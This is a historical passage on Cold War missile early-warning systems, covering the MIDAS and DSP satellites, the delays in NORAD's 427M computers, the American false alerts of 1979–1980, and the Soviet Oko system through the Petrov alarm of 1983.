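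Drew Ex Machina's *The Promise of MIDAS* (2023) describes the first sensor as a telescope with 27 lead sulphide detectors on a turntable that rotated twice a minute. An improved version had 175 detectors, rotated six times a minute and could detect an intercontinental missile from up to 7,800 km away. Since a booster burns for four to seven minutes, the first version would have scanned it 8 to 14 times and the improved one 24 to 42 times, minus any scans made while the missile was still in moist air. Repeated scans help distinguish a moving missile from a stationary bright spot.

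The Air Force planned to place the satellites in polar orbits, generally about 3,700 km up. Estimates of the number needed ranged from 8 to 24. A full constellation could watch almost all of the Earth's surface and give up to thirty minutes' warning of a launch.

The main scientific doubt concerned clouds. High cloud tops lie above most of the water vapour, so they can reflect sunlight to a satellite with little loss. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that reviewers feared these reflections would trigger false alarms in the detectors. Ignoring faint signals would have reduced the problem, but the system would also have missed missiles that gave off only faint signals.

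Engineers could not resolve this by calculation alone, because the rate of false warnings depends heavily on how bright the background is, which they did not know. The Air Force began measuring the background from balloons in 1959. It then used a high-flying U-2 aircraft and two satellites, Discoverer 19 and Discoverer 21, which it launched in December 1960 and February 1961. Over the next five years, several more satellites carried small infrared instruments for the same purpose.

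### Nine launches

In February 1959 the Air Force planned to have MIDAS operating by 1962. By March 1961 it expected to need more than two dozen further test flights and had moved the date to January 1964. The outcomes below are from Drew Ex Machina for the first five flights and from *Space-Based Early Warning* (Waldron and Richelson, 2007) for the rest.

| Flight | Launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
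| MIDAS 1 | 26 February 1960 | Destruct charges exploded by accident as the stages separated |
| MIDAS 2 | 24 May 1960 | Tumbled in orbit; recorded 30 minutes of infrared data |
| MIDAS 3 | 12 July 1961 | A solar panel failed; lost power after five orbits |
| MIDAS 4 | 21 October 1961 | Wrong path during launch, then loss of control and power; shut down after a week |
| MIDAS 5 | 9 April 1962 | Wrong orbit; power failed on the sixth orbit |
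| MIDAS 6 | 17 December 1962 | Booster broke up after launch |
| MIDAS 7 | 9 May 1963 | Worked for 47 days and detected nine missile launches |
| MIDAS 8 | 12 June 1963 | Booster failed |
| MIDAS 9 | 18 July 1963 | Detected one missile and some Soviet ground tests |

The first six failures came from boosters, solar panels and control systems, not the infrared sensor. They occurred before the sensor could do much work, so three years of flights produced little information about clouds. Sources disagree about the one possible success. Drew Ex Machina reports that MIDAS 4 apparently detected a Titan missile ninety seconds after lift-off, while Waldron writes that none of the first four satellites detected a missile.

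### The decision to wait

In March 1959 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that the government could not yet justify building MIDAS. After MIDAS 3 failed, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara appointed a group under Jack Ruina, the head of ARPA, to examine the programme again.

According to NORAD's summary, the group concluded in December 1961 that MIDAS would probably work against liquid-fuelled missiles, but perhaps never against solid-fuelled ones, which burn for a shorter time. The group thought the design was so complicated that it would probably be too unreliable to deploy, and that no system would be ready before 1966. According to Drew Ex Machina, the group also called the management "awful" and thought an operational system would take ten years at the current rate of success. It did not recommend cancellation. It believed a simpler MIDAS could probably detect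 a mass attack and would meet an important military need.

The Air Force kept pressing for deployment. In a memorandum of June 1962, summarised by Richelson, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, warned the service not to use test launches as cover for deploying an operational constellation. In August McNamara ordered the Air Force to drop all deployment plans. General Bernard Schriever, who commanded its development work, objected that some of the supposed obstacles were not real problems and that the country needed to commit to a system. After MIDAS 6 failed in December, McNamara's deputy replied that several other projects together might provide the same capability at less risk.

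Holding the satellite back had become easier by then. Photographs from American spy satellites had shown in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than expected, and new American missiles were making Strategic Air Command less dependent on its bombers. Officials who had believed in the missile gap in 1959 might have judged the same technical evidence differently.

The 1963 results showed that the reviewers were right about the satellites' unreliability, and the early designs would have been useless in service. But the results also supported the Air Force, because MIDAS 7 detected launches of Minuteman and Polaris, both solid-fuelled missiles, only seventeen months after Ruina's group had doubted that this would be possible in the next few years.

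### The Defense Support Program

The Pentagon still did not deploy the satellites after these successes, because questions remained about their cost and what else they should detect. Three more test launches followed in 1966. The June launch failed, but the satellites launched in August and October worked for a year and detected 139 American and Soviet launches. One or both picked up the very faint plume of a new Soviet submarine-launched missile. The Air Force then committed to an operational system, which it named the Defense Support Program (DSP) in 1969.

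Unlike MIDAS, DSP used geosynchronous orbit. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*, some estimates called for twenty or more satellites in low orbit, whereas two in geosynchronous orbit, each staying over roughly the same part of the Earth, might be enough. At about 35,800 km, however, a satellite was nearly ten times higher than MIDAS, so a plume directly below it would appear almost a hundred times fainter. DSP's telescope had about 2,000 detectors, and the entire satellite rotated six times a minute to sweep the telescope across the Earth.

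In 1966 and 1967 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that could put a warhead into partial orbit and attack from the south, where the missile-warning radars might not detect it until minutes before impact. Air Force headquarters asked whether this programme's first satellite could fly in 1969, but then decided that the threat was not urgent and kept to launches in 1970.

The first satellite was inspected from May to October 1970. At the launch site, inspectors found metal filings that had shaken loose from its protective cover, and technicians cleaned it without delaying the launch. It was launched in early November (Richelson gives the 5th and The Space Review the 6th), but a fault in the rocket's upper stage left it in the wrong orbit. The Air Force tested it against American missile launches but did not rely on it for warning. The second satellite, launched in May 1971, was the first to enter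 operational service. It was stationed over the Indian Ocean, where it could watch Soviet and Chinese missile fields.

### What the delay cost and bought

Infrared satellites watching Cuba in October 1962 would have let NORAD check for a missile plume when Moorestown reported an attack on Tampa. The 1959 schedule would have had them in orbit by then, but pressing ahead with it would not have provided this check, because none of the satellites of the time worked for more than about a week. A constellation of twelve would therefore have needed twelve replacements a week, or more than 600 launches a year. Even with the 47-day life of MIDAS 7, it would have needed about 93 launches a year.

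The delay therefore did little harm before 1963 and more afterwards. A reliable system might have entered service in the mid-1960s if the Air Force had pursued the simplified design urgently after MIDAS 7. Until DSP was ready, commanders had less warning and no infrared check on their radars. New over-the-horizon radars made up some of the missing warning time in the later 1960s, because they could detect a launch within five to seven minutes. But they too relied on radio waves, so they did not provide dual phenomenology.

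In return, the Air Force avoided paying for a large constellation of short-lived satellites. It gained measurements of the natural background, a sensor that could detect fainter missiles, and an orbit that needed far fewer satellites. The early DSP satellites were designed to last about fifteen to eighteen months and lasted longer.

The absence of false alarms from MIDAS is weak evidence in favour of the slow schedule. MIDAS never became operational and sent its data to engineers, so a mistaken detection could not have reached commanders as a warning. The two programmes also used different sensors and met different needs. The Air Force could wait years for a better satellite, but a radar delivered in 1970 would have been no use against missiles that were in Cuba in 1962. Officials were also less afraid when they chose to wait, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effects of waiting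 from those of a calmer period.

The individual errors are better evidence. The Titan II launch caused alarm at Moorestown because nobody had arranged launch notices, a fault the Air Force corrected within about a day. On 28 October the crew tested its software on a system already on duty, before a second radar was ready. Both failures happened because the network went into service before its procedures and backups existed. Some precautions would have taken very little time. The Air Force could have required launch notices from the first day without delaying the radar.

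DSP also produced surprises, despite its slow schedule. Richelson reports that one satellite detected intense infrared signals five times in October and November 1975, once for more than four hours. Some officials feared that the Soviet Union was trying to blind it with lasers. Analysts eventually concluded that burning pipelines were the most likely source.

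## 1968–1985: NORAD's unfinished computers and the false alerts of 1979 and 1980

By the early 1970s the United States used infrared satellites and several kinds of radar to watch for missiles, and officers at NORAD relied on computers to combine the reports. NORAD's underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, had opened in 1966. Its staff expected the original computers to fall behind the growing workload and immediately began planning better ones. The Air Force started the replacement programme, called 427M, in 1968. The new system was due in 1976, but the date slipped to November 1981. In the meantime the unfinished system was put into use, and four times it sent American command centres false reports of a Soviet attack.

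The General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 427M several times. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a network of 84 computers with more than 10 million software instructions, divided into three segments:

- The Communications System Segment handled every message between NORAD and the outside world, including reports from the sensors and warnings to other command centres. One of its two computers processed live data while the other stood by. GAO considered this the most critical segment, because all communications depended on it.
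- The NORAD Computer System processed and displayed the missile-warning data. It also handled less urgent matters, such as personnel records and airfield data.
- The Space Computational Center tracked satellites and debris. This helped with missile warning too, because a rocket body falling out of orbit can look like a warhead.

### Standard computers for an unusual job

In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, decided that the major commands should all use the same family of Honeywell computers. NORAD objected that the machines would be inadequate for missile warning, but the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force overruled it.

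The main difficulty was speed. A warning computer has to process each report almost as soon as it arrives, even when many arrive together, which engineers call real-time work. An Air Force review group later found that the standard hardware and software were not designed for this. Programmers had to write extra, more complicated routines to make the machines respond quickly enough. This work cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software spending, and left less for the warning programs themselves.

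The computers also lacked capacity. By 1978 NORAD had put off 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely, and it tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit by less accurate methods than planned.

The programme's management made matters worse. Eight contractors worked on 427M under four Air Force contracting offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The programme office was in Massachusetts, nearly 3,000 km from Cheyenne Mountain, and NORAD's commander asked three times for it to move closer. In 1975 the Air Force moved the programme's managers to Colorado but left control of the contracts in Massachusetts. In 1977 an independent Air Force group recommended a single manager for all the contracts, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. That year NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that largely duplicated one the company already had with the Massachusetts office. NORAD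 took over all the contracts in September 1979.

GAO compared the programme with the time that NORAD typically needed to replace a computer system.

| Stage | Typical months | Months for 427M |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, bidding and contract | 34 | 34 |
| Site preparation and delivery | 12 | 26 |
| Software conversion | 12 | 69 |
| Testing, up to initial operational capability | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 64 | 155 |

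The last stage of testing was due to take 26 months and end in November 1981, so it must have begun in September 1979. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), a summary of testimony to Congress, the Air Force accepted 427M that same month despite its known deficiencies. Commanders therefore relied on the system throughout its final testing. GAO had warned the Air Force about the computers in 1978, and had also recommended a redesign and a more reliable power supply, but the Air Force had taken no effective action. In September 1980 the Air Force's Inspector General put the programme's excess cost at $80–100 million. He reviewed nine sensor and command-centre programmes and judged only two to be failures: 427M and the FSS-7, the type of radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon.

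### Alarms from real objects

Some of the alarms of this period were unrelated to the new computers. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains the three steps by which American officers assessed a possible attack. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. These conferences were routine, and officers held more than 1,500 in 1979. The second, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and set off the first measures to protect American forces. The third, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president, and nobody had ever called one.

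On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo, one of three on the west coast, reported that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The report prompted a threat assessment conference by telephone. William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at four in the morning and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war. The rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. The officer considered doing so, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed while he waited. The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

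Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also produced a high-confidence track. It too was following a real object, which turned out to be falling space debris. An officer could therefore wrongly suspect an attack even when the sensor was working properly.

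The alert of March 1980 involved a real missile, one of four that the Soviet Union launched from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. Soon after launch, a warning system can give only a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan. The fan for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Officers called a threat assessment conference, Strategic Air Command (SAC) raised its readiness, and the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war began to roll at its base near Washington. The conference ended five minutes later, when trackers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

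A better computer could not have entirely prevented either alarm. GAO accepted that similar alarms might occur, because no designer can allow for every exception.

### 9 November 1979

427M produced its first serious false alarm about two months after the Air Force accepted the system. According to the U.S. Space Force, engineers at Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new attack-warning software, using a simulated world war on a backup system that was supposed to be off-line. During the test, simulated data entered the live system and appeared on displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon as a mass attack. The transmission lasted three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

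Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a secret memorandum, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there noticed discrepancies that a real attack would not have produced. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

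Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation and the National Security Archive say NORAD took eight minutes to issue its assessment. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

NORAD had meanwhile put its fighters on alert, and ten took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he was informing the president within two weeks of the event, though he also had a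 reason to be reassuring.

Newspapers soon reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Staff had meant to run the simulation, but it was unclear how it had reached the operational displays. NORAD appointed a review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, which spent four months on tests and analysis. In a letter sent with the board's report, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), identified the failed device as the Message Generator Recorder. The board could not reproduce the failure, even in a last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger left open whether the error came from a person, the computer or both.

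NORAD knew beforehand that testing software this way was risky. Its officers told Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer, but the request had been turned down for lack of funds. Developers therefore had to test unfinished software on computers that were on duty or could be connected to those that were. This was the most direct established cause of the alarm. Hartinger wrote that NORAD still needed a separate facility to finish 427M without disturbing the operational system.

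The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not been told about it. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply insulting and the Soviet concern reasonable. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

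### More test data in March 1980

Brown assured Carter in November that NORAD had made sure the error could not happen again. From then on, nobody was to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But memoranda in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) record that test data passed as real twice more within four months.

On 5 March, engineers were checking a new radar on the west coast that was not yet on duty. Its computer processed a simulated target as a real one and sent it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of 427M, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. One memorandum attributes the error to the operator there, and another to an incorrect order from the United States.

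The new precautions made test data easier to recognise. A general at NORAD monitored both tests. Before the second, staff gave all users 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights and opened a telephone line between the centres. Officers recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. However, the precautions could not keep test data out of the live system, which a separate test facility might have done.

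### The failed chip

The 1980 errors that most alarmed Brown came from equipment that was supposed to be working normally. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A minicomputer put each message into its final form. A 46-cent chip in that computer began changing some of the zeros to twos, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

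In the usual computer codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one faulty output on the chip would have been enough to change a 0 into a 2. This may be why the false numbers consisted mainly of zeros and twos. The error was intermittent and affected messages differently, so the command posts received different numbers at different times.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD's officers also had no display of the messages they were sending to everyone else, and no program compared those messages with the data the computer had used to produce them.

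The first sign of trouble came on 28 May and lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and then cleared, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter. Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes the SAC duty officer had ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first report, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first report, the Pentagon's display began to show an attack. It later listed 220 land-based missiles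 as having landed, though none had.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the appropriate people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

The response nevertheless continued for half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures required the Pacific commander's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when such a conference was called. The plane took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert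 a minute later.

According to Robert Gates, then on the White House staff and later defence secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he believed that everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was about to telephone Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

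The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, and Odom wrote that he had monitored that night's conference. However, Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November, and he may have combined two incidents.

### A second alarm during the repair

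NORAD's attempt to find the fault caused the next alarm. Its engineers added a program meant to stop further false messages, then ran the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. The computers were still connected to SAC and the Pentagon. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews again went to their bombers and started the engines.

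NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists the incident among the threat assessment conferences, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers kept it below that level. The president's airborne command post did not move. A separate test facility would have let engineers look for the fault without risk of alerting bombers.

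Even then the diagnosis was not certain. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip was responsible, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. Engineers also checked more than 3,000 wires and found errors that they had to correct, at least nine months after the Air Force had accepted the system.

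### How much protection the officers had

Brown told Carter and the public that human safeguards had worked. He argued that the short flight time of missiles made a partly automated system necessary, and that the people supervising it would catch its mistakes. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not come close to launching its weapons. They considered starting bombers' engines a sensible precaution, many steps short of an attack.

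But the officers could override the computer only because they had other data. SAC and the Pentagon received reports directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. The northern BMEWS radars still reported only to NORAD, as they had since 1960. SAC could check the false reports of submarine-launched missiles against its own satellite and radar data. For the 2,020 land-based missiles, it had to rely on the satellites and on what NORAD told it about the BMEWS radars.

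It also helped that no real launches occurred during the alerts. Scott Sagan, who studied the false alarms of the Cuban crisis, argues that a Soviet missile test during one of these alerts, or serious tension with Moscow, could have made the outcome more dangerous. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If 55 tests were spread evenly over the 17,520 half-hours in a year, the chance of one falling in any given half-hour would be about 1 in 320. The chance is low for a single alarm but grows with each additional one, and tests were probably more frequent at some times than at others. Even if a test had coincided with an alert, officers would have had to mistake a few launches for the hundreds on their screens.

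Hart and Goldwater were more worried about a missed attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack that followed. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD paper, records that NORAD turned off its output to the other centres for several minutes on 3 June, which stopped the false messages but would also have stopped a true one. Brown was concerned about the longer term, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

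### Repairs

After the second June alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which left its officers without some of the displays they used for detailed assessment. It then changed the routine messages to report only the state of the communication line, not missile counts. A new display let officers see what they were sending to other command posts, and an alarm sounded if the system transmitted a real warning.

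New software checked each message from beginning to end for alterations. One method was a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result does not match. A simpler check is a single parity bit, which records whether the number of 1 bits in a message is odd or even. It would catch a change from 0000 to 0002, which alters one bit, but not a change to 2020, which alters two. Either check works only if the computer calculates it before the data reach the faulty part.

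SAC also changed its procedures. Until June 1980, its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, he had to wait until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

The separate test facility opened in Colorado Springs in September 1980 and was due to be complete the following March. It reproduced the functions of 427M, so engineers could test new software under heavy loads without using the live system. It cost $16 million, at most a fifth of 427M's budget overrun. Once senior officials considered it urgent, they approved it in less than two months.

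### Procurement rules, planning and haste

Hart and Goldwater saw this speed as evidence that the ordinary rules for buying computers were harmful. The Brooks Act of 1965 required approvals from several agencies, and a typical upgrade of a warning system took five to seven years. The senators wrote that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same procedures that applied to machines for processing military pay, and they recommended an exemption.

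GAO found no connection between these rules and the failures. Its comparison of schedules supports this, because the contract stage of 427M took the normal 34 months and the long delays came afterwards. NORAD had not used the usual method for buying a specialised system, because the Joint Chiefs had already chosen the computers. However, GAO worked quickly, mainly at NORAD's headquarters, and did not examine whether the approval process was too slow in general. Still, NORAD had said that it had no test computer in 1979 because it lacked money, not because of procurement law.

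In testimony in May 1981, GAO blamed the programme's problems mainly on poor planning, poor management and the attempt to fit NORAD's needs to a particular kind of computer. This is consistent with the procurement rules not being at fault, since the decision to impose standard machines was separate from the procedures for buying them. These causes explain the delays better than the alerts, which GAO attributed in its report to faulty procedures and to software that did not check outgoing messages.

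The standard computers probably contributed indirectly to the November alarm by making the software harder to write, which helps explain why engineers were still testing it three years after the system was due. Their link to the June alarms is weaker, because the chip that failed was in a minicomputer, not one of the large standard machines. Whichever computers NORAD used, any competent reviewer of the message format could have asked what would happen if a zero changed to another digit.

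The Air Force spent nearly six years converting software for 427M, a job that usually took one, so the alerts cannot be blamed on a rushed programme. But as with the hurried radars at Thule and Moorestown, commanders relied on 427M while engineers were still testing it. The delay may have encouraged this, since the original computers dated from 1966 and their replacement was already three years late.

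If the Air Force had instead kept the old computers on duty and tested 427M alongside them until November 1981, all four false attacks would have appeared on a system that nobody was using to alert bombers. Running both would have required more money, space and staff, and the old machines might not have coped with the newer sensors. A chip could also have failed after the trial ended. But engineers would have had two years to discover that the routine messages could turn into attack warnings.

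Later events further supported GAO's criticism of the planning. In 1981 NORAD planned to fully replace 427M by 1988. By September 1985 that date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985). NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at other commands, and ageing parts were becoming harder to maintain. The uninterruptible power supply that GAO had been requesting since 1978 was still two months away. NORAD had dealt with the known causes of the earlier alerts, but the system continued to report false events.

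## 1972–1995: Soviet and Russian warning satellites and radars

While NORAD was replacing its computers, the Soviet Union was building its first warning satellites. Until then it had relied on radars on its own territory. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that these radars might have given Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack, and that the satellites were meant to double this. A plan drafted in 1972 combined the satellites with two types of radar. Over-the-horizon radars would detect launches in America by bouncing radio waves off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Ordinary radars would track the warheads as they approached. According to Podvig's 2002 history of the system, the tracking radars mattered partly because they used different physics from the satellites, which is the idea behind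 dual phenomenology.

### A view from the side

The designers called the satellite system Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Its satellites viewed American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile appeared above the edge of the Earth against dark space. The American DSP satellites looked down at Soviet missile fields and had to pick out a plume against the Earth. Each Oko satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that ranged from about 600 km to 39,700 km above the Earth. It completed the orbit twice a day, moving slowly through the highest part, over the northern hemisphere.

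To see a missile against a dark background, the satellite had to be no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Once the missile had climbed high enough, the satellite's line of sight ran past it and missed the Earth. The missile had to reach about 140 km if the satellite was at 12 degrees, but only 24 km if it was at 5 degrees. The geometry is the same as for the radars that watched Cuba in 1962.

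Each satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so four were just enough for continuous coverage. The full design had nine, which put an average of 2.25 satellites (9 × 6 / 24) on watch at any time. Their coverage overlapped so that if the sun or its reflection from clouds blinded one satellite, another might still have a clear view.

Analysts have usually attributed the sideways view to poor Soviet infrared sensors, but Podvig gives other reasons as well. A satellite fixed above the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet soil. Early Oko satellites lasted less than two years on average, so the more expensive launches into geosynchronous orbit made little sense. Planners also wanted the system to warn only of a large attack by land-based missiles. They deliberately left out submarine-launched missiles, which they did not consider a serious threat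 to Soviet strategic forces.

The main telescope had a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor. The satellite sent its data directly to the Serpukhov-15 control centre, about 70 km south-west of Moscow, where a computer assessed whether a bright spot was a missile. Smaller telescopes provided a wider view in infrared and visible light, which operators could watch only as a supplement to the computer's assessment.

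### From first launch to acceptance

The Soviet Union launched its first Oko satellite, Cosmos-520, on 19 September 1972. Of the first 13 satellites, launched by the end of 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground. This destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

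Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) dates the system's formal acceptance to December 1982. The table combines that date with the satellite counts from his earlier history.

| Date | Working satellites | What they could watch | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Two at most | Probably test launches from California | Limited service |
| 1980 | Four | Probably test launches from California | Limited service |
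| February–March 1981 | Four or five | Operational missile bases | Limited service |
| 1982 | Seven | Operational missile bases, continuously | Accepted into service in December |
| June 1987 | Nine | Operational missile bases, continuously | In service |

In 1978 the military accepted Oko for limited combat service, even though its satellites were following paths about 30 degrees too far west to see the American silos. Podvig suspects that only the ground control centre began operating that year. Controllers did not move the satellites into useful positions until early 1981.

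When the military fully accepted the system in December 1982, two of the nine planned satellites were still missing. The Soviet Union launched two more in the first nine months of 1983, but one never reached its working orbit and the other failed in August. It had also planned to put satellites in geostationary orbit, where they would observe the missile fields from another direction. In 1981 it informed the International Telecommunication Union, which registers such positions, that the first would be in use in 1982, but the first operational satellite did not reach its position until May 1984.

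The designers also did not yet know enough about the natural and man-made lights that the satellites would see. General Yuri Votintsev commanded the Soviet missile-defence and warning forces from 1967 to 1986. In *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"; Поздеев, 2019), a collection of memoirs by and about him, he recalls that the satellites had to recognise a launch within two or three minutes, against the lights of American cities and thousands of aircraft taking off with afterburners every day. Engineers did not fully understand the effects of solar flares, or of a satellite passing from sunlight into the Earth's shadow. They improved the equipment and software through experiments that simulated the most difficult situations. By Votintsev's account, the system reached its required performance only in the mid-1980s, so the military had accepted it two or three years too early.

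Votintsev wrote with hindsight. Officers in 1982 knew about the missing satellites and the repeated failures, but they may not have known how far the software fell short.

### Pressure to accept unfinished equipment

Forden and colleagues write that Oko's hardware "had been rushed into service", but do not say who rushed it. The evidence of pressure is better for the two over-the-horizon radars that the same forces were testing in the same years, one near Chernobyl in Ukraine and the other near Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Far East.

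In Pozdeev's volume, the chairman of the state commission that examined these radars describes a dispute with Vladimir Markov, a senior official in the radio industry. Markov wanted to give the radars to the troops as quickly as possible, so that faults would show up in service and industry could fix them later. The chairman says that new equipment often reached the troops this way. One computer had components that ran for only 76 hours between failures, until military engineers raised that to 600 hours.

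The commission found that the two radars would probably detect a mass launch but could not reliably detect single missiles. Signals from the radar near Chernobyl crossed the polar ionosphere, which disturbed them in ways the designers did not understand. The commission's chairman refused to accept the radars as a finished system, despite pressure from many sides, including the government's Military-Industrial Commission. He returned the Chernobyl radar to industry for more work and put the Far Eastern one into trial operation. It went on combat duty in June 1982.

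The chairman had an interest in appearing firm, but the military never accepted the pair as a system, which supports his account. Senior officers could therefore refuse an unfinished sensor, at least when tests made its faults obvious. Oko's faults were less obvious, and the military had more reason to accept it early. American Pershing II missiles were due to arrive in Europe in 1983, and Soviet planners were starting to give early warning a larger role. This could have made commanders impatient, but it does not prove that anyone ordered them to meet a deadline. The programme was already late, and, as with NORAD's 427M computers, the military began to rely on the system before it was ready.

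The operators' equipment had also needed many corrections. General Vladimir Strelnikov, the first commander of the early-warning army, recalls that only two people watched the main warning centre's four-metre console, which had about a hundred indicators that were hard to tell apart. On a large numerical display, the figure 1 could have four contradictory meanings. At the main centre, the signal "Attention" meant that a sensor had detected a missile with low confidence, but at a radar site it meant that the target display was full. At the officers' suggestion, the designers later replaced the numbers with Russian text. Strelnikov writes that Anatoly Savin, Oko's chief designer, accepted his advice to involve officers in designing the command centres where they would work.

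### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15 on the night of the alarm. Seven satellites were working, and one of them, Cosmos-1382, was near the highest point of its orbit with the American missile fields in view. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and the computer reported that a missile had taken off from the United States. Over the next few minutes it reported four more and raised the warning to "missile attack".

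The computer sent the alarm on before Petrov had assessed it. According to Podvig, the alarm went automatically to the command post of the early-warning army and apparently passed through the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, which controlled the nuclear forces. Senior commanders had special displays for such warnings. Petrov had to assess the alarm and report his conclusion along the same route.

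Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software but found no fault. The operators watching the satellite picture could not see any missiles. Petrov told the army command post that the alarm was false.

He later gave several reasons for this judgement. Relations with the United States were tense, but he thought an attack without warning unlikely, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new.

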